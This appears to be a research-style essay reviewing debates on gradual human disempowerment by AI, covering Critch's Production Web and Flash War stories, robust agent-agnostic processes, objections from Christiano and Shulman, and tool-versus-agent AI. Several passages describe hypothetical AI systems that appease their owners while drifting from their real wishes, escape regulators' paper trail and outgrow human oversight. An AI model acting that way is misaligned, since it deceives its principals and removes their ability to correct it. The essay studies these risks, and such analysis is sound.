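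One of the two fictional examples of Type 1 is the Production Web, in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. The other involves a program much closer to a tool, which scientists release for free and which answers questions about people using public and purchasable data. Employers use it to check whether job applicants are likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the program learns from those arrests.

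This program only answers questions, and the employers who use it presumably want honest staff. A check of its accuracy might be reassuring, because its predictions are partly self-fulfilling. If one employer stopped using it, applicants would still face all the others who do. The story is invented and the harm falls well short of extinction, but it shows how a tool could contribute to structural harm without an obvious malfunction or a malicious user.

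Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, includes Type 1 among the core readings for a thesis that has since become better known. Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without a sudden leap in AI or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and they could drift away from those interests once they no longer need it.

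Davidson (2025), in the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this is a separate kind of risk. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital that AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax any money that AI systems earn for themselves. This suggests extreme inequality among humans, with some of them keeping power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and if their AI systems are aligned, those systems will warn them truthfully of a coming disaster. Davidson therefore thinks that the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those catastrophes.

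Even if Davidson is right, the split between misalignment and misuse is incomplete. As he points out, power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, because the elite let markets and culture take their course. The people who lost out would not be victims of misuse in any ordinary sense, and the AI systems might have done what their owners asked.

Davidson's argument that capital owners will keep control is also questionable, because legal ownership does not guarantee real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings resisted losing their powers, and one was executed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who can see their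 influence disappearing may well fight to keep it. Whether they would succeed depends partly on how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" is, as Davidson puts it, and he complains that the thesis is too abstract for anyone to judge this.

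## Competition that continues whoever takes part, and whether aligned AI would stop it

Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, tried to describe that pressure in more detail a year later. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or system is the cause. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many actors.

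A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many actors that tends to continue no matter which of them carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front picks the way, but people can change places without changing where the group ends up, so the process is also agent-agnostic. It is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one member to leave the group. Critch suspects that some routes to an AI catastrophe are similar. Shutting down or aligning one company's system might not be enough to prevent the catastrophe, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

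Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argues in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. He would therefore ask whether a market has monopolies, unions and independent regulators. He thinks the most likely disasters of this kind are market failures, which might require new antitrust action against AI firms.

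### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with something close to tool AI, although he was not writing about that policy. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which studies a business's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then find that they can let the software direct their staff. Businesses whose managers still read every recommendation are slower, so they lose ground to the others. This is the argument that competition turns tools into agents, even if no business wants an agent except to keep up.

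The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and robot-made goods. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. The companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

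In version 1a, software replaces the managers before the engineers. Version 1b reverses that order. Version 1c keeps the order of 1a, but some banks automate themselves in response, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By then, closing the companies would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. In all three versions, automation increases, human control declines, and the result is extinction.

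Critch explains the common ending with a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that slows down to consult people loses business to companies that don't, and the economy returns to its course. If this is right, one can predict the trend without knowing which jobs will go first or which companies will lead. The explanation also suggests two kinds of remedy, both of which Critch thinks are arguably necessary. Developers could give every system a strong preference against human extinction, and governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure. Critch also thinks some RAAPs are good, and would like companies to compete to supply effective regulation.

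The three versions end the same way because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate a robust process but aren't evidence that the economy is one. One commenter objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Critch himself cites policy research that found industries sometimes race to the top or the middle on safety, not only to the bottom.

### A war that is both an accident and a RAAP

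In another of Critch's stories, the Flash War, two hostile countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, they only report to human officers, who have public orders to answer any attack with total destruction. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, which starts a war that kills everyone.

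This is plainly an accident, and a more reliable detector would make it less likely. But a false alarm is so dangerous only because each country deters threats with threats of its own, and Critch regards this mutual deterrence as an essential cause too. "Accident" and "RAAP" can therefore both describe the same event, and each suggests a different way to prevent it.

In the version with human officers, the detector is only a tool, like the submarine tracker, but the result is the same if the officers obey. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and did not pass it on as an attack. A human in control can therefore break the loop, given enough time and a willingness to depart from the plan.

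### Whether aligned AI would prevent the Production Web

In the discussion below the essay, several researchers argued that Critch's stories depend on ordinary misalignment. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management assistants are not aligned with their own users. If they were, she added, people could ask them to work out how to cooperate.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, asked at what point a company with aligned AI would act against its shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but for its shareholders' benefit, and would let them have the proceeds. If air and water were running out, its machines would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not tell the board what was happening.

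Critch replied that the board might have stopped listening. He imagined a board that meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that the company is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never agree to stop. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and fears that small shortfalls will compound. His example is 0.9999, which is nearly 1 but comes to nearly zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

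Christiano answered that an AI system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a "paradigm example of being misaligned". He seems right about the end of the story, where the companies let their owners die. But Critch's account of the boards is still useful because it explains why people might see the misalignment coming and fail to correct it.

#### How much it costs to care for people

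Christiano also doubted that competition would force anyone to abandon human needs, because meeting them is cheap. Suppose that owners on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner saves only 95% and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to saving, then when the economy has grown 10,000-fold, her wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so her share of the economy is about 69% of what it was. Christiano wrote that it would fall "by about half", so the correct figure helps his case. He added that taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

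The calculation covers the cost of providing for people, but not the growth lost while waiting for them to make decisions. A company that grew at half the average rate because it had to wait for human approval would keep only 10,000^(−1/2), or 1%, of its original share. Critch's boards face this loss of growth. He agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thought that companies which ignored human values would gain a considerable advantage early on. Neither he nor Christiano estimated how much human supervision slows a company down. The size of that slowdown matters even more for tool AI, which by definition works under human direction.

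#### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments would stop the Production Web if their AI advisers were honest. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up roughly 40% of the world economy. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. Aligned advisers would tell their leaders that an unregulated race was going to kill them along with everyone else. The few governments that mattered could then agree to slow down, and could bear the losses. Shulman concluded that aligning each system with its user would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. He also said that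 the situation would change if AI allowed small countries or firms to match the great powers.

Jesse Clifton replied with a Flash War scenario that involves no serious misalignment. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems honestly recommend instant retaliation as the best strategy, and the leaders accept. Once something triggers the policy, the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so bad at forecasting the result. Clifton answered that leaders who had seen a system do well at other tasks might assume it was good at this one, especially if rushed, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Clifton's case is the most persuasive counterexample in the discussion because the systems fail through incompetence rather than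 bad aims. Better alignment would not help unless it also made the systems better at judging their own limits.

In 2021, Critch guessed that there was at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He said both of these personal estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

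#### When the people drift

Critch then described a case in which the users' own aims change. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a subculture in A comes to care more about efficient business and power. AI systems aligned with this subculture make A so productive that B feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. The change is too gradual to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate, and the two subcultures eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from.

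Christiano asked why people who care about human flourishing could not invest just as shrewdly and keep their influence. Critch answered that simple aims, such as growth, are easier to share, so the subcultures would cooperate with each other better than A and B do. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch replied that companies can still make deals that benefit both sides. That is true of companies with any aims, so it does not explain why the power-seekers would have the advantage.

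His summary of the danger does not depend on that advantage. He wrote that each part of the Production Web could be aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running, while the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture. The subculture seeks growth and power but does not set out to kill anyone, and its AI does as it asks, so neither misuse nor misalignment describes the case very well.

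Rohin Shah suggested that the Production Web needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. Tool AI would remove much of the alignment failure, because it has no aims of its own. But the story begins with businesses giving up a tool because their competitors have, so a failure of coordination could still lead them to replace tools with agents.

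### What happens when one company slows down

If AI development is a RAAP, one company's restraint should make little difference. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But with so small a gap, a rival could soon train the kind of model Anthropic put off, so the delay may have more effect on which company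 first builds a dangerous system than on when one is built.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI progress. The group thinks the essay is a step in the right direction but relies too much on a slowdown within the United States. Making the risk very small would probably take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

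Besides waiting, however, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's capabilities to safety work, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. The delay itself also shows that competition does not determine everything a company does, because Anthropic chose to accept the disadvantage.

### The shift from reading to acting

There is also some evidence about the first step of the Production Web, in which software that advises becomes software that acts. *How are AI agents used?* tracks the add-ons that let AI agents do things outside a conversation. These add-ons are called "tools" in the study, but they have little to do with tool AI. Some let an agent read data, some help it reason, and "action" tools let it change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February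 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. The number of software packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. The study had download figures for about a fifth of the packages, and these did not show whether anyone used a tool after installing it. The study also counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. About 90% of the downloads were of packages for software development and other computing work, and most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration.

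The figures do not show why the shift happened. Competition may have forced some businesses to adopt agents, but others may have found them convenient. The study describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" and not yet materialised, although it mentions changes in the job market for junior software developers. People are giving AI more power to act, as Critch's story would predict, but there is no sign yet of an economy that has escaped human control.

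### Keeping AI a tool when competitors use agents

Supporters of tool AI need to address the worry that competitors with agents will drive tools out of the market. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer an answer for Scientist AI, the proposed system that explains the world without acting on it.

They answer that the core of Scientist AI, called the Predictor, can stay free of goals while the system around it acts. Ordinary code, which people can read and audit, could search databases, run simulations and carry out tasks, with the Predictor as the guardrail on each action. A company could then have many of an agent's abilities without an agent's goals hidden inside a trained model.

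This shows how a system without goals at its centre could still be useful, but it doesn't show that the system could keep up with competitors. The checks take time, and a competitor can skip them. A competitor can also train its model on the results of the model's own actions. This is a common way to improve agents, but Bengio and colleagues exclude it because it would reward the model for steering the world. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent to later work, along with the question of whether their safety guarantees hold when several Predictors interact, as systems do in Critch's stories. The combined system also might not count as a tool, since it could carry out long tasks with little human direction.

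Whether a company acting alone can keep its AI a tool depends largely on how much human direction slows its growth. If the difference is like the gap between saving 95% and saving 99%, a careful company will lose some market share over a very long time. If human direction halves the company's growth, the company will become insignificant and its customers will end up using agents anyway, so a restriction on agents would have to bind its competitors too. Shulman's argument suggests how governments might come to impose one. The advisers in his argument don't need to be agents, because they only have to tell leaders the truth about where the race is heading. A reliable forecasting tool could do that too, provided that the leaders consulted it and could agree on how to respond.
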